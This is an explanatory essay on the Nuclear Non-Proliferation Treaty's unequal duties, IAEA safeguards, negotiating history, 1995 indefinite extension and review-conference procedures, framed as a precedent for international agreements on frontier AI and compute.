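# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for unequal duties and universal review in AI agreements

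## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty ask of each group of states?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The United Nations, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons NPT 2026* (2026), counts 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, are nuclear-weapon states. The rest, the non-nuclear-weapon states, have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. Both groups have promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but no article sets a date by which the five nuclear-weapon states must give up their arsenals.

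People who design international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) study this treaty because they see a similar problem in AI, where a few states hold a dangerous capability and all states face the danger. That capability is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Producing it takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and many proposals would measure and regulate compute. A capability-holder is a state where frontier AI can be produced, or whose companies can produce it. An agreement might therefore give capability-holders special duties.

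AI governance proposals often borrow explicitly from the NPT. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections under the NPT. Carl Robichaud, who makes grants on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, discussed that proposal in the magazine Asterisk. He compared compute to enriched uranium and plutonium, the scarce inputs that make a bomb program visible, but warned that the analogy quickly fails in other respects. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagined a few leading countries agreeing that any high-risk training run on their territory, perhaps any run above a compute threshold, would need an independent auditor's approval in advance. Such an agreement would mainly burden the states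 that have the capability, whereas the NPT's inspectors spend nearly all their effort on states without nuclear weapons.

### Two classes and a cut-off date

Article IX(3) divides states into two groups. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967, according to the text on the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) treaty page, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The article names no countries, but five had met the condition by that date. The cutoff was already eighteen months in the past when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so no other state could join the group by testing a weapon.

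The definition depends on a past event, regardless of what weapons a state has now. On a literal reading, a nuclear-weapon state that dismantled its last warhead would keep that status. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, cannot become a nuclear-weapon state however many warheads it builds. Only five of the nine nuclear-armed states are nuclear-weapon states in the treaty's sense, so it helps to keep the two terms separate.

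The parties could in principle move the date by amending the treaty, but the class of nuclear-weapon states is practically closed. Article VIII(2) requires approval by a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. The Board has 35 seats, so more than thirty governments could each block an amendment. Even a successful amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it.

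### The duties, article by article

| Article | Duty or right | Whom it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Transfer no nuclear weapons; help no non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | Nuclear-weapon states | Nobody, under the treaty |
| II | Do not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear-weapon states | The IAEA, indirectly, through safeguards |
| III(1) | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use | Non-nuclear-weapon states | The IAEA |
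| III(2) | Export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards | All parties | The exporting government; the IAEA inspects the material in the receiving state |
| IV | Use nuclear energy peacefully; share the technology | All parties | Nobody, under the treaty |
| VI | Pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith | All parties | No inspector; the parties debate it at review conferences |
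| X(1) | Withdraw on three months' notice | All parties | The withdrawing state judges its own reasons |

Article I bans nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including allies, private groups and other nuclear-weapon states. The ban on assistance is narrower. A nuclear-weapon state may not assist, encourage or induce a *non-nuclear-weapon* state to get the bomb, but it may help another nuclear-weapon state with its designs as long as it transfers no weapon. The article does not limit how many weapons the five may build or how much they may improve them.

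Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive nuclear weapons, not to manufacture them or acquire them in some other way, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The drafters did not define "manufacture", which leaves room for a state to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two routes to bomb fuel, and call the work civilian. Robichaud writes that a country can stay within its obligations and still come "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon". A smaller gap is that neither Article I nor Article II forbids one non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another with a weapon design, because Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states and Article II concerns only what a state gets for itself.

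The export condition in Article III(2) covers part of that gap. No party, nuclear-armed or not, may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce bomb-usable material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. This includes states outside the treaty. India, for example, is not a party and has nuclear weapons, but it missed the 1967 cutoff, so the treaty defines it as a non-nuclear-weapon state and exporters must require safeguards for what they sell there. The condition does not apply to sales to the five nuclear-weapon states. The drafters did not list the covered goods, and according to Robichaud, suppliers did so in a 1974 "trigger list".

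Article IV contains what non-nuclear-weapon states get in return, or the most tangible part of it. It affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, provided they respect Articles I and II. It also gives all parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and the duty to facilitate that exchange. Parties that are in a position to help others develop peaceful uses are to do so, with particular regard to developing areas. No article sets a quantity or a price for any of this. (Article V did address price. It promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea engineers took seriously in the 1960s, at a charge that left out research and development.)

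Article VI, the disarmament clause, commits "Each of the Parties" to pursue negotiations on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, on effective measures towards nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. This is broader than the way diplomats and journalists commonly describe the clause, as the nuclear-weapon states' side of the bargain. The United Nations, on its own page, also describes the treaty as the only binding multilateral commitment to the goal of disarmament "by the nuclear-weapon States".

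The Article VI duty on disarmament, which is supposed to balance the inspections, formally binds Fiji as much as the United States. In practice only states with nuclear weapons can reduce them, and nobody reads the article as giving the two countries equal work. But the wording still disadvantages the non-nuclear-weapon states. Articles I and II each name the group they bind, whereas Article VI gives the five nuclear-weapon states no separate task and sets no deadline. What Article VI legally requires is also disputed.

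### Who inspects whom

The treaty's inspections, called safeguards, are accounting and on-site checks by the IAEA to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III(1) requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere under its control. Each of these states signs its own comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a common template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*.

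Baker describes how safeguards work at a reactor or fuel plant. The state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. Operators record what material enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors then check these records every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, by counting and weighing containers, taking samples and reviewing camera footage. They measure many containers roughly, to catch a large theft from a few of them, and measure a random sample precisely, to catch small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what one bomb needs, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics think those figures are two to eight times too high.

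The procedure starts from what the state declares, and that was its great weakness. In the early 1990s inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to a bomb by using secret facilities. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to many more places. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by 30 June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not.

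The protocol greatly affects what the agency can conclude. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, it could confirm that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75. In 61 others it could confirm this only for declared material, because it had not finished looking for undeclared activity.

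Some non-nuclear-weapon states have been late even with the basic agreement. Article III(4) allows eighteen months from the start of negotiations, but in mid-2025, 55 years after the treaty took effect, three parties still had no comprehensive agreement in force. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that Guinea and Somalia have since completed theirs, so at most one party still lacks an agreement.

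The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has instead made a voluntary offer agreement, under which the IAEA may inspect certain civilian sites. The agency's finding for 2024 covered only nuclear material "in selected facilities", which had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore take material out of inspection without breaking any rule, whereas the same act by Japan or Brazil would be grounds for alarm. The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International noted in its coverage of the 2023 findings that the agency does not have access to every nuclear facility in these five countries. Inspectors do not visit warhead stores under the NPT, and nobody measures progress on Article VI.

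This understandably causes resentment. In a 2025 working paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, the treaty's caucus of mostly developing countries, insisted that further safeguards must not erode the rights of states that have already renounced nuclear weapons, and that work against proliferation must run in parallel with disarmament. The purpose of inspections can explain why Article III treats the two groups differently, but not why Article VI, on disarmament, has no checks of any kind. Inspections exist to show that a country has no bomb program, and France, for example, is already known to have nuclear weapons.

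The treaty sets no penalties for breaking even the duties that are inspected. If the IAEA's Board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear-weapon states. The Board itself also favours states with advanced nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 13 of its 35 seats as reserved for them, and offers this as one model for balancing leading AI powers against other states.

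Inspection also depends on access to the sites. In June 2026 the agency's Director General told the Board that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian sites hit by military attacks in June 2025. Those sites had held 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA (2026) could not verify any of it.

### Members, outsiders and the way out

The figure of 191 parties includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts it in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) because the legality of its exit remains in dispute. The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026) gives 190 members and treats North Korea as having renounced the treaty. In May 2026, during that year's review conference, North Korea's UN envoy declared that the country was not bound by the treaty, according to official media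 cited in CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). If North Korea is counted, 186 of the parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. The most recent to join was Palestine, in 2015.

Four states have never joined the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. The first three have nuclear weapons and could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving the weapons up. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has none. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA inspects only particular facilities and materials, under what it calls item-specific agreements.

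On paper, leaving the treaty is not hard. Article X(1) lets a party withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. No court or conference has to agree. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of those events. Nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states both have this right, but it matters more to the second group because the treaty bars them from having the bomb.

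Iran is now publicly considering whether to use its right to withdraw. In September 2026, after months of war with the United States and Israel, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). On 23 November, the foreign ministry's spokesman repeated that Iran had not decided, while parliament was considering withdrawal, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不擴散核武器條約》締約國，尚未決定退出* (2026). Iran was still a party to the treaty that day and was still obliged to give the IAEA the access it was withholding.

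## Why did states without nuclear weapons accept unequal duties and make them permanent?

Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is formally easy, but only North Korea has ever announced that it was doing so. The non-nuclear-weapon states have therefore largely chosen their unequal duties, and in 1995 they let the treaty become permanent. They won fairly modest changes to the text before they signed it. Most of these governments probably joined because they feared that a neighbour would build the bomb, or because they relied on an ally that did not want them to build one.

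### Three years of bargaining

The split between states with and without nuclear weapons is older than the treaty negotiations. In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish proposal that, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Then and Now*, asked countries with nuclear weapons to keep control of them and all others not to make or acquire them.

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament negotiated the treaty in Geneva. An internal U.S. State Department history lists its members as five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned countries. Only three of the five future nuclear-weapon states took part. China was not a member, and France never took its seat because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise.

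For some years the committee made little progress. George Bunn, then the chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, told PNNL, a US national laboratory, that the main obstacle was American support for a "multilateral nuclear force", a plan for NATO allies to operate nuclear missiles together. The Soviet Union would not accept any arrangement that brought West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States had in effect dropped the plan, and the two superpowers could agree on what became Articles I and II.

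The non-nuclear states had meanwhile set a standard for the treaty. In the autumn of 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly, and according to the United Nations record of the debate, the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee then submitted their own. The Assembly followed the non-aligned draft in resolution 2028 of 19 November 1965, the United Nations' *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966). The resolution called for a treaty that had no loopholes, contained "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and was a step towards disarmament. The Assembly did not define an acceptable balance, so each government could argue for its own interpretation.

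On 24 August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts with eight articles. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as an intention, and Article III, on inspections, was blank because the superpowers had not agreed on it. The table compares the final treaty with the main requests that other governments made that year, as reported in the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*.

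| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the aim of disarmament talks from the preamble into a binding article | Mexico | Article VI |
| Commit the nuclear powers to stop making weapons | India, Romania | Refused |
| Extend inspections gradually to the nuclear powers' civilian plants | Sweden | Refused; voluntary offers instead |
| Limit the treaty's duration, with an easy exit at the end of each term | Italy | A 25-year term, without the easy exit |
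| Give security guarantees to states that renounce the bomb | Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), Romania, Nigeria, India | A separate Security Council resolution |
| Let every party develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes | Brazil, India | Refused; Article V promised the benefits of such explosions |
| Have the review conference check the aims in the preamble too | United Kingdom | Article VIII(3) |

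Mexico's request succeeded partly because it was mild. Its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, told the committee in September 1967 that insisting on specific disarmament measures in the near future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. He reasoned that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude agreements with each other, but could promise to pursue negotiations in good faith. Canada's delegate quoted this approvingly a few weeks later, according to the United Nations record. A leading non-nuclear state therefore proposed the loose wording of Article VI itself, because it judged that a stronger clause would prevent agreement on the treaty.

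American officials also saw that they had to offer non-nuclear states something. Memoranda in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* describe these states' fear of being "frozen indefinitely into second class status" and a US wish for a more balanced text.

The superpowers made concessions in three rounds. One delegate noted with satisfaction in the United Nations record that the draft of January 1968 had grown from eight articles to eleven. That draft included the duty to negotiate that Mexico had proposed. In March, largely at Sweden's urging, the superpowers added the words "at an early date" and a specific mention of nuclear disarmament. They also let a majority of parties call further review conferences every five years, where the first drafts had provided for only one. In the last changes, which a reprint of the United Nations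 (1968) draft dates to 31 May, they strengthened Article IV by adding equipment and materials to the information that parties were to exchange.

Bunn describes inspections as the biggest issue still open in 1966. His *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) explains that negotiators thought a ban on transferring weapons would be very hard to verify. Before China's first test in 1964, for example, an inspector could hardly have shown that the Soviet Union had not given China a weapon design. A ban on manufacture, which applied only to the non-nuclear group, was easier to check. This is a fair technical reason for some of the inequality in Article III, but it does not explain why Sweden's proposal was refused, because inspectors can count uranium at a civilian plant in Britain as easily as at one in Sweden.

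The superpowers kept security guarantees out of the treaty. A document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that the two co-chairmen instead offered a draft Security Council resolution, which the Council adopted in June 1968 as resolution 255. In it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signalled that they would seek immediate Council action to help a non-nuclear party that suffered a nuclear attack or threat. Each could veto that action. Romania had also asked for a promise that they would not use nuclear weapons themselves, but none of the three made one.

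### Where the 25-year term came from

Both superpowers at first wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. *Networked Nonproliferation*, by Michal Onderco, a political scientist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, traces the change. The Americans expected objections, and a background paper from February 1967 shows they hoped the review clause would answer them. They had told some allies that non-nuclear states could use the review conference to demand evidence that the treaty was leading towards disarmament and not merely preserving a nuclear monopoly.

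The allies were not satisfied. A West German official worried that the treaty would prevent German industry from keeping up with modern technology. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared an unchangeable treaty to an "iron corset" that would burst. Italy proposed a term of "X years" that would renew automatically for every party that did not give notice six months before it ended. Neutral Switzerland also objected, writing that non-nuclear states could not tie their hands indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their arms.

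The Soviet Union rejected the easy exit but accepted a limit on the treaty's duration. The superpowers set it at 25 years, apparently because the nuclear age was barely 25 years old, and left a majority of the parties to decide what would happen after that. West Germany would have preferred five to ten years. When Italy tried to bring back the exit clause in 1968, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote an agitated note to his Italian counterpart. Italy eventually voted for the treaty without the clause.

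On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The sponsors had made a concession by changing "endorses" to "commends" in the resolution, as the United Nations record shows. According to a reprint of the United Nations (1968) resolution, 62 countries signed the treaty on 1 July, the day it opened for signature.

### Why governments signed

Diplomats often explain the treaty as a grand bargain in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The drafts partly support this. Articles IV and VI grew because non-nuclear states asked for more, and the superpowers agreed because they wanted signatures. But Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that the popular picture of three equal pillars (peaceful technology, non-proliferation and disarmament) is diplomatically convenient and hides a conflict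 between stopping the spread of weapons and stopping the superpowers' arms race.

The late arrival of France and China also counts against the bargain theory. Both joined only in 1992, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), so for the treaty's first 22 years two of the five nuclear-weapon states had no duty under Article VI. About 140 states had still joined by 1990. If they had joined in exchange for disarmament, one would expect more of them to have waited for France and China.

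A better explanation for many of these states is that they wanted their neighbours to stay unarmed. The clearest evidence is from Latin America. Its governments opened their own treaty against nuclear weapons, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, for signature in February 1967, six months before the superpowers had a joint draft of the NPT. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, counts more than 20 initial signatories. These states wanted a region without nuclear weapons whether or not Washington and Moscow promised to disarm. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that a state that joins a nuclear-weapon-free zone and the NPT shows its neighbours that it is not seeking weapons, so they have less reason to start an expensive arms race. The logic was weakest between rivals such as Brazil and Argentina, which both kept unsafeguarded nuclear programmes and stayed out of the NPT until the 1990s.

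For the industrialised countries that could most easily have built a bomb, alliances probably mattered more. Italy and West Germany, which had complained loudly in Geneva, signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. Onderco credits American conventional military aid, the promise to defend allies with US nuclear weapons, and nuclear sharing, under which allies host American bombs. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional because protection depended on giving up nuclear ambitions. He cites archival work by the historian Jonathan Hunt on separate bargains within alliances. Alliances don't explain every ratification, since Ireland, the first country to ratify, was neutral and had no such protection.

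Critics have often described the treaty as a cartel, in which the two superpowers agreed to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. There is good evidence that both applied pressure. In March 1968 Moscow instructed its ambassadors to explain the Soviet position on the draft to heads of state and foreign ministers, as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memo to Soviet Ambassadors to Notify Heads of State* (1968) shows. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show American officials trying to head off late Mexican amendments. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, both superpowers wanted to preserve their duopoly and avoid new nuclear powers whose behaviour might be destabilising.

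But the treaty worked poorly as a cartel at first. France and China qualified to join as nuclear-weapon states but refused for more than two decades. China denounced the treaty as a device of the two superpowers, while France said it would behave as if it had signed. India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina also stayed out, so pressure was least effective on the states with the most serious nuclear programmes.

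Joining also restricted states less than the text of Article II suggests. In the same declassified papers, US officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build weapons. Australia's prime minister at the time wanted to keep a nuclear option. A government that wanted this could sign the treaty and still keep most of its options.

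No single rea­son covers every country that joined.

India and Brazil pressed hardest for limits on the nuclear powers but mostly stayed out of the treaty, while many states that joined early had asked for little. The concessions made the treaty respectable enough to sign, and governments decided whether to sign it based on their local security.

### Why India refused

India was open to a non-proliferation treaty. It was one of the eight non-aligned countries behind the 1965 resolution, and in December 1967 it co-sponsored another that urged the Geneva committee to finish its work. But it insisted throughout that the treaty should stop the nuclear powers from making more weapons as well as stop other states from acquiring them. India thought a treaty that did only the second would legitimise the growth of existing arsenals.

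Others shared the complaint. In November 1968 a delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Geneva negotiators had worked quickly only when "disarming nations which were already disarmed", according to the United Nations record.

India was also worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1964, and was outside both the treaty and, at that time, the United Nations. A Security Council resolution offered little reassurance against such a neighbour. India also wanted to develop its own peaceful nuclear explosives, which use the same technology as bombs and would have kept a weapon within reach. It abstained in the vote of June 1968 and has never signed the treaty. Its argument from principle and its interest in keeping the option of a weapon were both reasons not to sign, so it is hard to tell from the record which mattered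 more.

### The extension of 1995

By the time the 25-year term ran out, the European allies who had demanded that limit wanted a permanent treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, saw the deadline as a chance to press for disarmament. The PIR Center (2025) describes the movement's members as the main opponents of indefinite extension. It also notes that many non-nuclear states had high hopes for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which governments had begun to negotiate in January 1994.

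Article X(2) required a majority of all parties to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". With 178 parties, that meant 90 votes. After a single fixed period, the treaty would have expired. With successive periods, the parties would either have to vote for each new period (a "green light") or each would begin automatically unless they voted to stop (a "red light").

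The best inside account comes from Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference in New York. Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, describe three rival drafts on 5 May 1995:

- Canada's draft, with 104 sponsors, would extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions.
- Mexico's would also extend it indefinitely, but together with disarmament goals and a stronger review process.
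- Indonesia's, on behalf of eleven non-aligned states, would extend it for 25 years at a time, on the red-light model.

Canada's draft appeared to have enough votes to pass. Dhanapala still thought the result was uncertain, because some of its supporters also liked Mexico's draft and the conference had not decided whether the ballot would be secret. He also believed that a divided vote would damage the treaty. So he negotiated a package with a group of 25 countries, and the conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May.

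The package had three decisions. The first strengthened the review process, with preparatory meetings that would discuss substance as well as procedure. The second set out "principles and objectives", including a test-ban treaty by 1996, early negotiations on a ban on producing material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. The third extended the treaty indefinitely. Dhanapala called the first two politically binding and only the extension legally binding.

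The wording of the extension let opponents stay silent without giving up their position. An early draft said the conference decided "by consensus". The final version stated only that a majority supported indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue.

Avoiding a vote required a separate resolution on the Middle East. Egypt had told Washington in 1994 that it would not support a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining the treaty. Fourteen Arab states then proposed a text that named Israel, which the United States would not accept. The compromise named no country, but called on all states in the region to join the treaty and accept inspections, and on all parties to work for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. When the Arab states declined to sponsor this weaker text, the United States, Russia and Britain did so.

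### How the supporters won

Indefinite extension was far from certain a few months before it was agreed. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) draws on a 2018 meeting at which diplomats from the main delegations compared memories and documents. It reports that barely half of the parties had attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, and that Western governments' own counts showed too few votes for an indefinite extension. The Western states and Russia responded with a campaign of visits and formal approaches to almost every capital, and collected signatures in advance.

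Some of the pressure was direct. According to participants, the White House contacted the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela, after which Mexico's chief delegate became quiet and Venezuela's chief delegate left the delegation. Dhanapala and Rydell write more cautiously that the Venezuelan left "reportedly because of disagreement with official policy".

Onderco doubts that coercion explains the outcome, because the United States could never have coerced every opponent. He argues in his book that the United States succeeded through partners that had influence where it had little, above all South Africa. South African diplomats had favoured a green-light extension, while the governing party had wanted a single short one. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled both after meeting the US vice president, Al Gore, in February 1995. South Africa had dismantled its own bombs, and few non-aligned states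 wanted to oppose Nelson Mandela's government. When ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference, they could not agree on a common position.

South Africa also proposed principles as a "yardstick" for disarmament, which gave doubtful governments a reason to accept a permanent treaty. A Canadian diplomat traced the idea to a conversation at a pool table near Southampton, but a senior South African official insisted that it came from his government's internal debate.

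Dhanapala himself had preferred extending the treaty in 25-year periods. Onderco (2019), in *The Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the NPT Extension*, lists him among the opponents of indefinite extension in an expert group that helped prepare diplomats for the conference.

### Did permanence give away the main leverage?

Many non-nuclear-weapon states feared in 1995 that they would lose leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states if the treaty became permanent. As long as it had to be renewed, they could demand concessions from the states that wanted renewal. Events before the conference fit this argument. The United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years, Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances, and on 11 April the Security Council adopted a new resolution on security assurances. The end of the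 Cold War would have made some of these steps easier anyway, but their timing suggests that the deadline helped.

The non-nuclear-weapon states could not have carried out the threat without hurting themselves. If the treaty had lapsed, the five nuclear-weapon states would have kept their arsenals, and everyone else would have lost the legal ban on their neighbours acquiring nuclear weapons and the inspections that support it. Article X(2) also lists only ways of extending the treaty, and Dhanapala treated the question as how long to extend it, although the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, writes that the parties could have chosen not to extend it at all.

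That reply is strong against a single fixed term, but weaker against Indonesia's proposal. Under a red-light extension, the treaty would have continued by default, with the next decision in 2020, so the parties could have kept a regular chance to bargain with much less risk of ending the treaty by accident. They would rarely, if ever, have voted to end it. Yet the nuclear-weapon states also had a great deal to lose, and would probably have made some concessions to avoid the uncertainty. American officials worried about Iran and Iraq, and about what Russia or Germany might do once a period ran out.

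The stronger criticism is that states without nuclear weapons could have obtained more in return for the extension. Participants in Onderco and Nuti's project recalled that the United States had been ready to consider legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but never had to offer them. Dhanapala and Rydell likewise describe a "lowest cost strategy". The five nuclear-weapon states took care to keep the extension free of conditions, even listing the three decisions on separate lines so that none would seem to depend on another. China and France tested nuclear weapons again within months. Governments concluded the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force, and the 1995 extension stands regardless.

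Egypt got a better deal than most because it made a threat it could carry out without endangering the treaty. It threatened to call for a vote that Dhanapala and the Western states badly wanted to avoid. The other non-nuclear-weapon states kept a similar power after 1995, since any of them could refuse to join a consensus at a review conference. Whether AI agreements should have expiry dates depends partly on the same question of who would suffer most if the agreement ended.

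## How do the review conferences work, and what have they produced?

Any party can block agreement at a review conference by refusing to join a consensus, although the treaty does not give parties that power. Article VIII(3) required only one conference, in Geneva five years after the treaty took effect, to check whether the parties were fulfilling the preamble's purposes and the treaty's provisions. After that, a majority of parties could request another at five-year intervals. They did so each time, and the 1995 package committed the parties to holding a conference every five years. The article does not require a conference to agree on a document, recommend anything or judge any party's conduct.

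The review conferences matter because the parties cannot realistically amend the treaty. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can demand a conference to consider it. But any nuclear-weapon state or member of the IAEA's Board can block an amendment by voting against it or, later, by not ratifying it. France, for example, could block a deadline for disarmament either way. The parties have never amended the treaty, and since 1970 they have put nearly everything they wanted to add into the texts of review conferences.

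### From preparatory committee to final document

A review cycle begins with a preparatory committee, open to all parties. Since the 1995 reforms, it has normally met for two weeks in each of the three years before a conference. The committee chooses the conference's dates and officers and drafts its rules. It is also supposed to discuss how the treaty is working and recommend action, but it often fails at this second task. The last session before the 2026 conference adopted neither recommendations nor a proposed decision on strengthening the reviews, according to *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings.

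The conference lasts about four weeks. After opening speeches, delegates divide the treaty among three main committees:

- Committee I covers disarmament, the bans on transferring and acquiring weapons, and assurances that nuclear-weapon states will not attack states without them.
- Committee II covers safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones.
- Committee III covers peaceful uses and everything left over.

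*NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, explains that the committee chairs draft reports from the discussions and the conference president assembles the final document from them. Three Cold War-era caucuses (Western, Eastern and non-aligned) divide the committee chairs among themselves, and in 2026 the chairs went to Finland, Kazakhstan and Ghana. China belongs to none of the caucuses. The caucuses are loose. The Western one, for example, includes both France and Ireland, which disagree about nearly everything to do with disarmament. Smaller coalitions often do more of the drafting. The best known is the New Agenda Coalition of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, which presses for disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states also consult among themselves.

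The conference does divide its costs differently between the two classes of states, with the nuclear-weapon states paying 55 percent and all other states paying 45 percent. In 2026 the United States wanted to change how the five nuclear-weapon states divide their share, and China responded by asking the United States to pay the $420,000 it owed, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

### Consensus and the unused vote

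The rules of procedure do allow a vote. Under Rule 28 of the draft rules for 2026, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, delegates must first exhaust all efforts to reach consensus on a matter of substance. If the matter still comes to a vote, the president postpones the vote for 48 hours and tries again to broker an agreement. After that, two-thirds of those voting can decide the matter, provided they make up more than half of the states taking part. Every party has one vote, and abstentions do not count. If 130 states voted, 87 could adopt a text even if the other 43, including the United States and Russia, objected.

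No review conference has adopted a final document by vote. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, most of them parties to the treaty, but it would probably gain very little from a vote. Non-aligned states already outvote the nuclear powers on disarmament in the UN General Assembly every year. A review conference can add the agreement of the states that own the weapons, but not if it adopts a text over their objections. Voting could also hurt members of the movement, because a majority might one day use it to condemn a government such as Iran's.

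Delegates have occasionally agreed on a text without a vote or complete unity. In 1985 they accepted a declaration saying that all "except for certain States" regretted the lack of a nuclear test ban, one of the conference's main subjects. The declaration also included the view of the states that disagreed.

### How binding is a final document?

Dhanapala regarded the 1995 decisions on reviews and disarmament principles as only politically binding. But in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, describes the disarmament undertaking that the nuclear-weapon states gave in 2000 as a legal commitment.

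The law of treaties supports a position between these. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a text adopted by consensus at a conference of parties can amount to such an agreement if the parties agreed on the substance. A passage explaining what a treaty article covers might therefore carry legal weight. A promise to do something new, such as publish the number of warheads, is harder to treat as interpretation, and a state could break it without violating the treaty.

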